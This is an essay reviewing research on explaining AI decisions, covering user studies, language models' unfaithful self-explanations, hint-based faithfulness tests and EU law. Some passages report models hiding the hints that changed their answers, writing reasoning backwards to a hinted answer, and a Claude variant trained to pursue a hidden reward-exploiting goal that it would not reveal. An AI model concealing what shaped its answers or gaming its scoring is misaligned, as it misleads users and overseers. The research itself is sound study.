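| Clips of random moments | 18% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the clips seem not to have helped on this question. The margins of error are wide, though, and the two groups with charts may not really differ.

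Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured the charts, since participants were asked what the agent values and the charts show exactly that. Clips might have done better if participants had been asked what Pacman does when a ghost corners it. The result still casts some doubt on the third premise, because an agent's priorities are a fact about its general behaviour, and people learned them best from reasons for single moves. However, they saw several charts for each agent, like a loan officer who reads a stack of files, and each chart was faithful and used the same few categories.

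There is some support here for the narrower form of the first premise, that people can learn about other cases from a reason for one output if the reason indicates which cases it covers. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested this more directly with counterfactuals. It randomly assigned people to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value ("with an income of 55, you would have been approved") or counterfactuals with a range ("with any income from 55 to 70"). Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in their decisions. This shows that an explanation of a single decision can improve understanding, but not that ranges are better than single values, which would take a direct comparison of the two.

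### Physicians reading chest X-rays

The largest of these experiments involved 220 physicians in the United States, who read chest X-rays in 2022 with advice from a simulated AI assistant called ChestAId. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight cases. ChestAId's advice was right in six and wrong in two, and came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. The physicians could accept the advice, change it or reject it.

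For some physicians, the assistant drew boxes on the X-ray around the areas that had led to its advice, which the researchers called a local explanation. For the others, it showed a typical X-ray of the same condition from its training data, with a note that it had found the two images similar. The researchers called this a global explanation.

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical image alongside |
|---|---|---|
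| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made significantly more correct diagnoses than those who saw typical images. When it was wrong, they made slightly fewer, but the difference wasn't significant, and two such cases per physician may have been too few to detect one. Physicians with boxes also took about four seconds less per case. Over all cases, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those with typical images. All the advice came with an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than advice alone.

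Radiologists did better with boxes only when ChestAId reported low confidence, and the other physicians only when it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that the other physicians were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of comparisons shown with low confidence.

The researchers measured trust by calculating how far each physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice and dividing this by the time spent on it. They call the result "simple trust" and interpret it as reliance without checking. It was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, so they warned that boxes could make people accept more errors. The warning is reasonable, but this measure is weak evidence for it. A physician who agrees just as often but takes four seconds less gets a higher score, and a physician might be quicker because a box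 makes the advice easier to check. Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong is better evidence, and it was very low with both explanations.

A bigger problem with using this experiment to compare local and global explanations is that the typical image of pneumonia is, by the definitions used here, a local explanation that works by example. ChestAId gives it as part of the reason for calling a particular X-ray pneumonia. The only general fact it contains is that the assistant compares X-rays with typical images. A global explanation would show the physician which conditions the assistant recognises well, which it tends to miss, and which kinds of X-ray it often gets wrong.

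The gap was largest when ChestAId correctly reported a rib fracture. In that case, 64% of physicians with boxes made the right diagnosis, against 46% of those with a typical image. A broken rib is easy to overlook, and a box shows where it is, while a picture of somebody else's rib doesn't. This is a good reason to draw boxes, but it also shows that the experiment compared how well the explanations helped physicians read the X-ray. The researchers never asked what physicians had learned about the assistant.

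### Satisfaction, understanding and performance

| Experiment | What people received | Check on understanding | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and Mueller | Weekly reasons, a general tutorial or neither | Self-ratings | Either explanation, compared with neither |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | One rule or all the rules | Ticking features, with different answer keys | One rule |
| Kulesza and colleagues | A general tutorial or none | Multiple-choice questions | The tutorial |
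| Huber and colleagues | Strategy summaries, saliency maps or both | Questions about the agents | Summaries |
| Septon and colleagues | Strategy summaries, reward charts or both | Questions about the agents' priorities | Reward charts |
| Chest X-rays | Boxes or a typical image | None | Boxes, for accuracy |

Only the two studies of agents gave people both kinds of explanation and tested them with the same questions, and which kind worked better changed when the local explanation improved. The third premise is therefore unproven as a general claim. There is decent support for the more modest claim that a global explanation can teach people things they don't learn from using a system. Whether it teaches more than a good set of local reasons seems to depend on what people need to know and how well each explanation is made.

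Users' satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to how much it improves their understanding or accuracy. Local explanations can keep users satisfied when a system is visibly going wrong, which matters to a company that wants to keep its customers. Reward charts gave people a much better understanding of the agents' goals than clips did, but did not leave them more satisfied. Physicians found boxes and typical images about equally useful, although their accuracy with the two differed by more than seven points.

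It is uncertain whether having an explanation improves performance at all. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified 13 studies of whether explanations helped clinicians perform better with an AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a plausible account of when global explanations are worth adding. In some of the studies it reviews, they improved understanding and kept people from trusting a model too much, while in others they only created more work. They helped with predictions from data, such as whether an offender will reoffend, where people can't check the answer and want to know how each variable affects it. The studies where they didn't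 help involved text, which people could read for themselves. Ease of checking also mattered in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. If the survey is right, a loan officer should gain more from a global explanation than someone who sorts emails.

Designers can offer both kinds of explanation. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), people who saw local and global visual explanations of two models put more trust in the one that was objectively more certain, and they relied on the two kinds about equally. The study recommends offering both, so that a user confused by one can turn to the other. The bank could print the two rules above the reasons for each score. An officer would then see at once that a high income counts against the self-employed carpenter in front of her.

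## When a language model explains its own answer

People who use chat models can ask them to explain their answers. Suppose the loan officer pastes the carpenter's file into a chat model, gets the answer "refuse", and asks why. The model replies that self-employed people's incomes vary, so a lender should see several good years first. Unlike a chart of Shapley values, this explanation contains a general rule, so the officer can work out which other applicants it covers. But nobody has checked the rule against anything, whereas SHAP calculates its numbers from the outputs of the model it explains.

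A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. When the officer asks why, it does the same thing, with its own answer now part of the text. Unlike MYCIN, it has no stored record of rules to print. Its internal state does carry information about the earlier text, so the explanation may reflect what led to the answer, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

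Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation is one that people find factually correct and logically coherent. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning of the model that gave the answer. The officer can judge whether the remark about variable incomes is plausible, but she can't tell from reading it whether it is faithful.

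### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer at once. They trained a more readable network to imitate the original. Its parts, which they call features, often respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They then followed the influence of one feature on another up to the answer, and found two paths running in parallel:

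- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other worked out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but when Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add separately, through adjustments to its weights that came with no description of the method.

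The reply is a good domain reason, since it shows why 95 is correct. It is also a fairly harmless guide to the model's behaviour, because anyone who believed it would predict the right answers to other two-digit sums, and the model would usually give those answers. The reply is more likely to mislead someone who wants to know the limits of the model's ability. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so she might expect the model to add two thirty-digit numbers at once just as reliably. The model's actual method, combining a rough estimate with a last digit, gives no reason to expect that.

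Lindsey and colleagues tested their evidence for the two paths by interfering with the original model. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in an academic citation, apparently because the model was adding the journal's volume number to its founding date. When they replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does seem to do arithmetic. However, their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to write up. The example therefore shows that a model's account of its method can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

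A model that writes out its steps before it answers is in a better position to explain its answer, because each new word depends on the words before it. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language research summary, gives one example of a faithful chain of thought and one of an unfaithful one. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal ones, which included a feature for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it.

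Task difficulty may explain some of this variation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer. It also cites evidence that models can keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. A chain of thought is probably more trustworthy for a long proof than for a loan refusal that the model could have produced without written steps.

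### Planting a hint

Tracing a single answer takes hours of expert work, so researchers usually test faithfulness from outside. They plant a cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write a chain of thought before they answer. The test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
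2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which it does. Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. It also depended on the hint:

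| Hint | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes the answer is C | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists C as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% |
| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. Young left it out of this comparison because it changed few answers and added no text to mention in the reasoning.

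The two hints at the top of the table are the most ordinary. A loan officer is unlikely to paste in a stolen answer key, but she might easily write that her manager thinks the applicant is a bad risk. If the model then refuses the applicant, its explanation may cite only income and leave out the manager's opinion.

With a simple keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. Another possible explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

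The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Young judged the same cases with a single AI judge and again with a keyword search backed by a panel of three AI judges. The overall rate was 69.7% by one method and 82.6% by the other, and for Qwen3.5-27B the rates were 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints about 75% of the time in Young's test but only 39% of the time in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which worded the same six kinds of hint less explicitly. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) also reports that faithfulness depends on where and how the model receives a cue.

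*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same question twice, so a single run is not definitive evidence. Young used settings that reduce this variation but asked each question only once without a hint. Some of the switches may therefore have happened by chance, in which case the model was right not to mention the hint.

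Hint tests may also be getting less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that the tests work only on models that the hints mislead, and expect this to become rarer as models improve. A model can also pass by mentioning the one cause that the researchers planted. In a real loan file, nobody knows in advance which of the forty facts made the difference, so there is no known cause to check the explanation against.

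Still, these results make the critics' first premise harder to dispute for chat models. The officer who looked at Shapley values was wrong because she applied a true statement too broadly. An officer who reads a chat model's reason might apply it only to the cases it covers and still be wrong, because the reason had no influence on the answer.

### Predicting the next answer

An officer may not care what happens inside the model as long as its explanation helps her predict what it will do next. Researchers call this *counterfactual simulatability*, meaning that someone who has read the explanation of one answer can predict the model's answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If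 it answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation misled the reader about how it would answer.

Chen and colleagues found real cases of this. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. It then said pork belly is not hard to find there.

An explanation's *precision* is the share of related questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer. Only questions that the explanation settles count, so a question about penguins counted but one about chopsticks would not. On yes/no questions, precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it made little difference whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer. Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (about 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation),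 though people's ratings agreed moderately with each other (0.39). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more informative.

Both models are now old, and the 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted from the answers alone. Mayne and colleagues supplied that comparison for 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explained its judgement. A second AI model then predicted the first one's judgement of a similar case, with and without the explanation. The similar cases came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues scored the explanations with a measure they call normalized simulatability gain:

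(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanation removed. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so each model's explanations helped on average. This is good evidence that stated reasons can carry information about how a model will treat other cases, and it counts against any version of the first premise on which they carry none.

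An explanation can be informative without drawing on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had reached the same judgement. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, and the difference was smaller in the other families. The researchers stress that a model's own explanation was consistently better, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. But most of the benefit came from having any competent explanation of the judgement. An experienced lender who guessed at the reasons for a refusal might help the officer nearly as much as the chat model does.

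The averages also don't show that in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

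All these predictions came from AI models, and the same kind of explanation seems to help people much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That gain of about 15 correct predictions in 700 could easily be chance. The AI judges in the study improved by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points, although Hong and Roth tested them on a larger set of questions.

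The participants' notes suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the next question, but not when the next question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail drew people away from a correct guess. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. GPT-4 is an old model and 28 participants is a small group, but Chromik and colleagues saw a similar rise in confidence with Shapley values.

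Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour from ordinary conversations, where nobody had planted the causes. An AI investigator looked for odd responses, edited the prompt, and ran the model again to see what changed. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function with inputs named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

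The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved a lot and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the same conversation. But when two small models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This is evidence against models having special knowledge of themselves, whereas Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage. Both findings could be right, because this experiment trained small models to answer yes or no, while Mayne and colleagues used ordinary explanations from mostly larger models. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to write explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

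Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none of them improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue that people already cope with this problem in each other. Nobody can inspect a colleague's neurons, and people often make up reasons after the fact without realising it, as MYCIN's physicians may have done. So we ask what someone would do if the facts were different, and we notice when their reasons contradict the ones they gave before. Chater and Myers recommend cross-examining AI in the same way, but warn that a capable system might pass every check and still be unreliable. A chat model also allows a stricter test that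 would be impractical with a colleague. The officer can change one fact in the file, run the model again several times, and see what it does, without relying on its account of what it would do.

### Agreeing with wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the second premise on chat models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from "Theta", an imaginary AI system that was wrong half the time. Some answers came alone, and others with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, or both.

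The explanations came from ChatGPT. For each question, the researchers asked it why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a paragraph for each.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

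Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with unexplained answers more often when the answers were wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers do not report that difference as significant. Explanations also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, whether or not the answer was right.

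Sources worked better. They raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might make an answer look more credible than it should.

Explanations can still expose a mistake that is easy to spot. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million. Agreement with wrong answers was 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and still 69.7% when it was contradictory. The maze experiments gave a similar result.

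These explanations gave reasons why an answer was true but did not describe how the system had reached it. Users don't always make that distinction. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, and nine believed its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions and citations encouraged this belief. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected it.

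Chat models therefore provide new evidence for both premises, though the reasons they give carry some information about other cases. Whether global explanations do better is a separate question, and several kinds exist for language models.

### Accounts of the whole model

Developers often publish a *system card* with a new model, which reports its results in tests of ability and safety. A system card is a kind of global explanation. Unlike a chat model's stated reason, it rests on observations, though it shares the limits of the tests. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Karvonen and colleagues add that, in the cards for that model and for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody can check independently,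 such as whether the model recognised a test without mentioning it. The cards mostly present those findings with caveats.

A user can learn things from such test results that she would not learn from any single explanation. Young found that Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer in 44.6% of cases on average and MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2%. An officer who knew this would have a good reason to keep her manager's opinion out of the prompt, especially with the Qwen model. But she still wouldn't know how either model treats self-employed carpenters, because no one tested that.

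A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a developer wants its models to behave. It is close to a knowledge-level account and has the same weakness, because the system may not act on the stated goals. A specification can include honesty as a goal, but a user would need tests to find out how often a model leaves out something that influenced its answer. The specification is most useful alongside such tests because it shows which results the developer would regard as faults.

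The officer could also ask the model to describe its own habits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risky options in economic decisions, without describing the behaviour in words. The models could then describe it when asked. This self-report is more impressive than the one in the addition example, because the models could not have copied the description from the training examples.

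Strong habits from deliberate training may be easier to report than ordinary ones, though, and deliberate training can also produce habits that a model doesn't report. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated scoring systems used in training. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features for it inside the model. GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures was also a general self-description, and it didn't hold in the next case.

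A self-description is at least easy to test. If the chat model writes that it treats salaried and self-employed applicants alike, the officer can submit twenty pairs of files that differ only in the type of job, several times each, and count how often the recommendation differs between the two files in a pair. If it differs often, she should trust that result over the model's description.

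## How much the field relies on single-decision reasons, and when they are enough

The critics' fourth premise is that XAI relies on reasons for single outputs more than people's needs warrant. This concerns both how common such reasons are and whose needs they fail to meet. If almost everyone who dealt with an AI system were an applicant questioning one refusal, explaining only single decisions would be enough.

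### Counting explanations by scope

The critics' evidence comes mainly from their own 2019 review of studies in which people evaluated explanations of reasonably complex AI systems, real or simulated. Mueller and colleagues write that "in most cases" participants received local justifications, which are reasons for single decisions. Participants had to work out the rest by *self-explanation*, making sense of the system from whatever material they had. Mueller and colleagues give no figure, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%.

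A few of the studies described how the AI worked in their opening instructions, and many others don't report their instructions. Some participants who seem to have been given only reasons for single decisions may therefore have heard a general description first. But few of the studies examined mental models directly, so the researchers would often not have noticed if self-explanation failed.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in May 2022, sorts the techniques that appear in user studies into global and local ones. Its table cites 47 works, with 34 under local explanation, 23 under global, and 10 of those under both. These are examples and not a full tally, but they suggest that researchers lean towards local explanations without neglecting global ones.

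How far the field leans toward single-decision reasons depends on what counts as an explanation. Ma's local group includes confidence scores, which Ma admits are not direct explanations, and the global group includes statements of a model's accuracy. Without these, the totals are 26 local and 20 global. Some of the remaining global entries explain very little. In one study, people learned whether a model that predicted incomes took marital status into account, which is a fact about the whole model but explains little about how it works. Also excluding studies that only described the training data or listed the inputs reduces the global group to 16.

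Ma's rule also depends on timing, so a set of typical examples is global if people see it when they start using the system and local if it accompanies a particular prediction.

More recent surveys don't always count explanations by scope. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 articles reporting 121 user studies, found in searches up to January 2024. They distinguish global from local explanations but classify the studies' explanations by interactivity, medium and type of interface, so their survey neither confirms nor weakens the claim of a local majority. The evidence for that claim comes from research more than four years old, and practice has since changed in both directions. Chat models supply a reason for any single answer on request, while their developers publish long reports on how whole models behave.

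Zhang and colleagues offer one indirect clue by counting the words in the definitions that the articles gave. In definitions of "explanation", "decision" and "recommendation" each appeared ten times, "model" seven times and "system" four times. In definitions of "XAI", "system" appeared 21 times and "decision" 13 times. Word counts are crude evidence, but these fit the pattern in DARPA's programme, whose stated aim was to understand systems but whose explanations were mostly about outputs.

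They also found that about half of the articles that described their explanations used interactive ones, which people could adjust or query. This makes the count even less clear, because people can use a local explanation they can query to explore the whole model.

### What different people need

According to Mueller and colleagues, psychologists have shown that learners' goals determine what counts as a good explanation. A fair judgment of whether the field relies too much on justifying single decisions therefore has to consider what people are trying to do.

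A local reason is enough for a refused applicant who wants to correct an error or improve her chances next time. It can point to a debt that the bank recorded twice or to the amount she needs to pay off, and she doesn't need to know how the model treats other applicants. To plan a year ahead, she would need a more general explanation, because she gets a local reason only after a refusal.

A clinician with one patient has to decide whether the system's advice for that patient is right. Local evidence helps if she can check it herself, as physicians could when a box on an X-ray marked a broken rib. But it can't show her whether the patient belongs to a group that the system handles badly, because that is a fact about the whole system. For example, if a skin-cancer model has learned from few patients with dark skin, a heat map over the mole won't reveal it. She needs a warning about that limit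 alongside the local evidence, while she is looking at a patient it applies to.

A daily operator has the most to gain from a global explanation, because she sees hundreds of outputs and has to decide in advance which ones to check. The critics draw on teamwork research by Gary Klein and others, who argue that team members can coordinate only if they can predict one another's actions. An operator may know exactly why an autonomous vehicle took each turn last week, but she still has to decide whether to send it down an unfamiliar road tomorrow. She could build a general picture from many local reasons, but that takes time, and the cases she most needs to know about may rarely come up.

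An auditor looks for patterns that no single case shows. Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at 70 points, deducts points, and approves anyone left with at least 50. One applicant loses 18 points for her debts and 5 for living in a poor district, so she scores 47. The bank tells her, truthfully, that her debts lowered her score the most. But with the same debts, she would have scored 52 and been approved if she lived outside a poor district. Every refusal letter could be just as accurate and never mention the district. The auditor would find the problem by testing the model on applicants who differ only in where they live, rather than by reading the reasons given for each decision.

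*A developer* needs both kinds of explanation. A local explanation can expose a bug that nobody thought to look for, as it did with the newsgroup classifier, but it won't show how widely the bug affects the model's decisions. She also depends least on other people's explanations, since she can run the model as often as she likes.

A person can move from one group to another. A clinician who uses a diagnostic system every day becomes an operator, and her needs change again with experience. Mueller and colleagues note that a knowledgeable user may no longer need detailed explanations, although explanations may have helped her get there sooner.

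By this standard, the premise is right about operators and auditors, doubtful about clinicians, and mostly wrong about applicants. The research seems to neglect operators. Zhang and colleagues found 46 experiments among the studies that used only quantitative methods, and identified just one as a field experiment, in which people used a system for four days. Only 57 of the 121 studies reported how much participants knew about the system's subject. Local explanations suit short sessions with people new to the task, because participants have one case in front of them and no later cases to plan for. Researchers may therefore favour local explanations as much because of how they run experiments as because of any theory of what explanation is.

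### The case for single-decision reasons

Some philosophers think the focus on decisions is correct. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Scott Robbins criticises the widely adopted principle that AI should be "explicable". He argues that the requirement should apply to decisions, not to whatever makes them, because people's moral claim to an explanation comes from the context of a decision and the harm it could do. On this view, a loan refusal needs an explanation whether a model or a manager made it, but a program that sorts holiday photographs doesn't need one, however opaque it is.

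The critics can accept nearly all of this. Robbins addresses when someone needs an explanation, but not what it should contain. The argument may even support the critics' case. A bank's choice to let a model score ten thousand applicants is itself a decision, and can do much more harm than any one refusal. By Robbins's standard, the bank should be able to explain that choice, which would require knowing how the model treats applicants in general.

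Robbins also objects to demanding explanations from AI. He argues that people can use an explanation to judge a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know this, they could automate the decision without machine learning. The objection would count against global explanations as much as local ones, but knowing which considerations are acceptable doesn't seem to be enough to automate a decision. A bank can know that debt is a fair consideration and religion is not, without knowing how much a debt of 4,000 should count against someone who rents her home, so it uses a trained model to find the weights.

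Another defence of single-decision reasons is that institutions owe them to the people they decide about. A bank that refuses someone a loan should be able to justify the refusal by showing her that it had good grounds. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who don't know why a system decided against them can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions. According to the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. These arguments don't depend on whether the applicant forms a good mental model of the system, so the experiments on understanding don't count against them.

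The critics' best reply is that a reason for one decision often fails to show that the decision was justified. Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten, who notes that someone may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it is consistent with a legal or moral code. The applicant from the poor district is in a worse position, because she has an accurate reason and doesn't know there is anything to complain about. To show that the bank treated her fairly, someone would have to state the rule the bank applied and check that it applied the same rule to others.

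In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right on moral grounds, arguing that people need explanations to advocate for themselves within institutions they can't easily leave. These explanations refer to rules, and they cover both how an outcome came about and what justifies it. An applicant who knows the rules can plan before she applies as well as object afterwards. So the moral case for explaining decisions to the people they affect is strong, but it doesn't clearly favour local reasons over general ones. It does favour relating general reasons to the person's own case, since few applicants want to study credit scoring.

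Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations that someone computes after the fact, such as LIME's. The objection he answers is that these are mere rationalisations, because the simple model that supplies the reasons works quite differently from the original. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), he replies that scientists use false models all the time and learn from them. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas:

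pV = nRT

The ideal gas law is pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. The law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. But at ordinary pressures their size and attraction make little difference, so leaving them out makes it easier to see what matters. A straight line that approximates a complicated loan model near one applicant could be useful for the same reason.

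This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an explanation has to copy the model's inner workings. It is a weaker answer to the critics, who worry about which cases the explanation covers. Chemists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid, so they don't use it there. The straight line would be a respectable idealisation if it came with a similar warning about the self-employed, but the loan officer usually doesn't get one.

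Fleisher's argument also applies to simple models that imitate a whole system, so it supports global explanations just as well. It shows only that simplified explanations *can* give understanding, so experiments are needed to test whether a particular chart does.

### What European law requires

Designers also give reasons for single decisions because the law sometimes requires it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision that significantly affects them (Article 15(1)(h)). Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons for the individual decision.

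*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. She had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic behind the check, or at least by not explaining properly why it couldn't. Another court had to enforce that finding and asked what the agency must do in practice.

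In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case, C-203/22, that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a complex formula or an algorithm is not concise and intelligible enough to comply. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must submit that information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

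The ruling combines global and local explanation. A procedure and its principles are general, but the company has to explain them through one person's data, and a statement of how the result would have changed is a counterfactual about her case. The words "actually applied" matter at least as much as the scope, because they require faithfulness. A plausible story composed afterwards would not meet that requirement. It is less clear how close an approximation such as LIME's has to be.

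The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, separates the two kinds of information more clearly. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The bank's model would therefore normally count as high-risk.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of single decisions. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken" and of the AI system's role in it. In a loan decision, those elements may include factors that the loan officer considered but the model didn't use,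 so a chart of the model's feature weights might not be enough.

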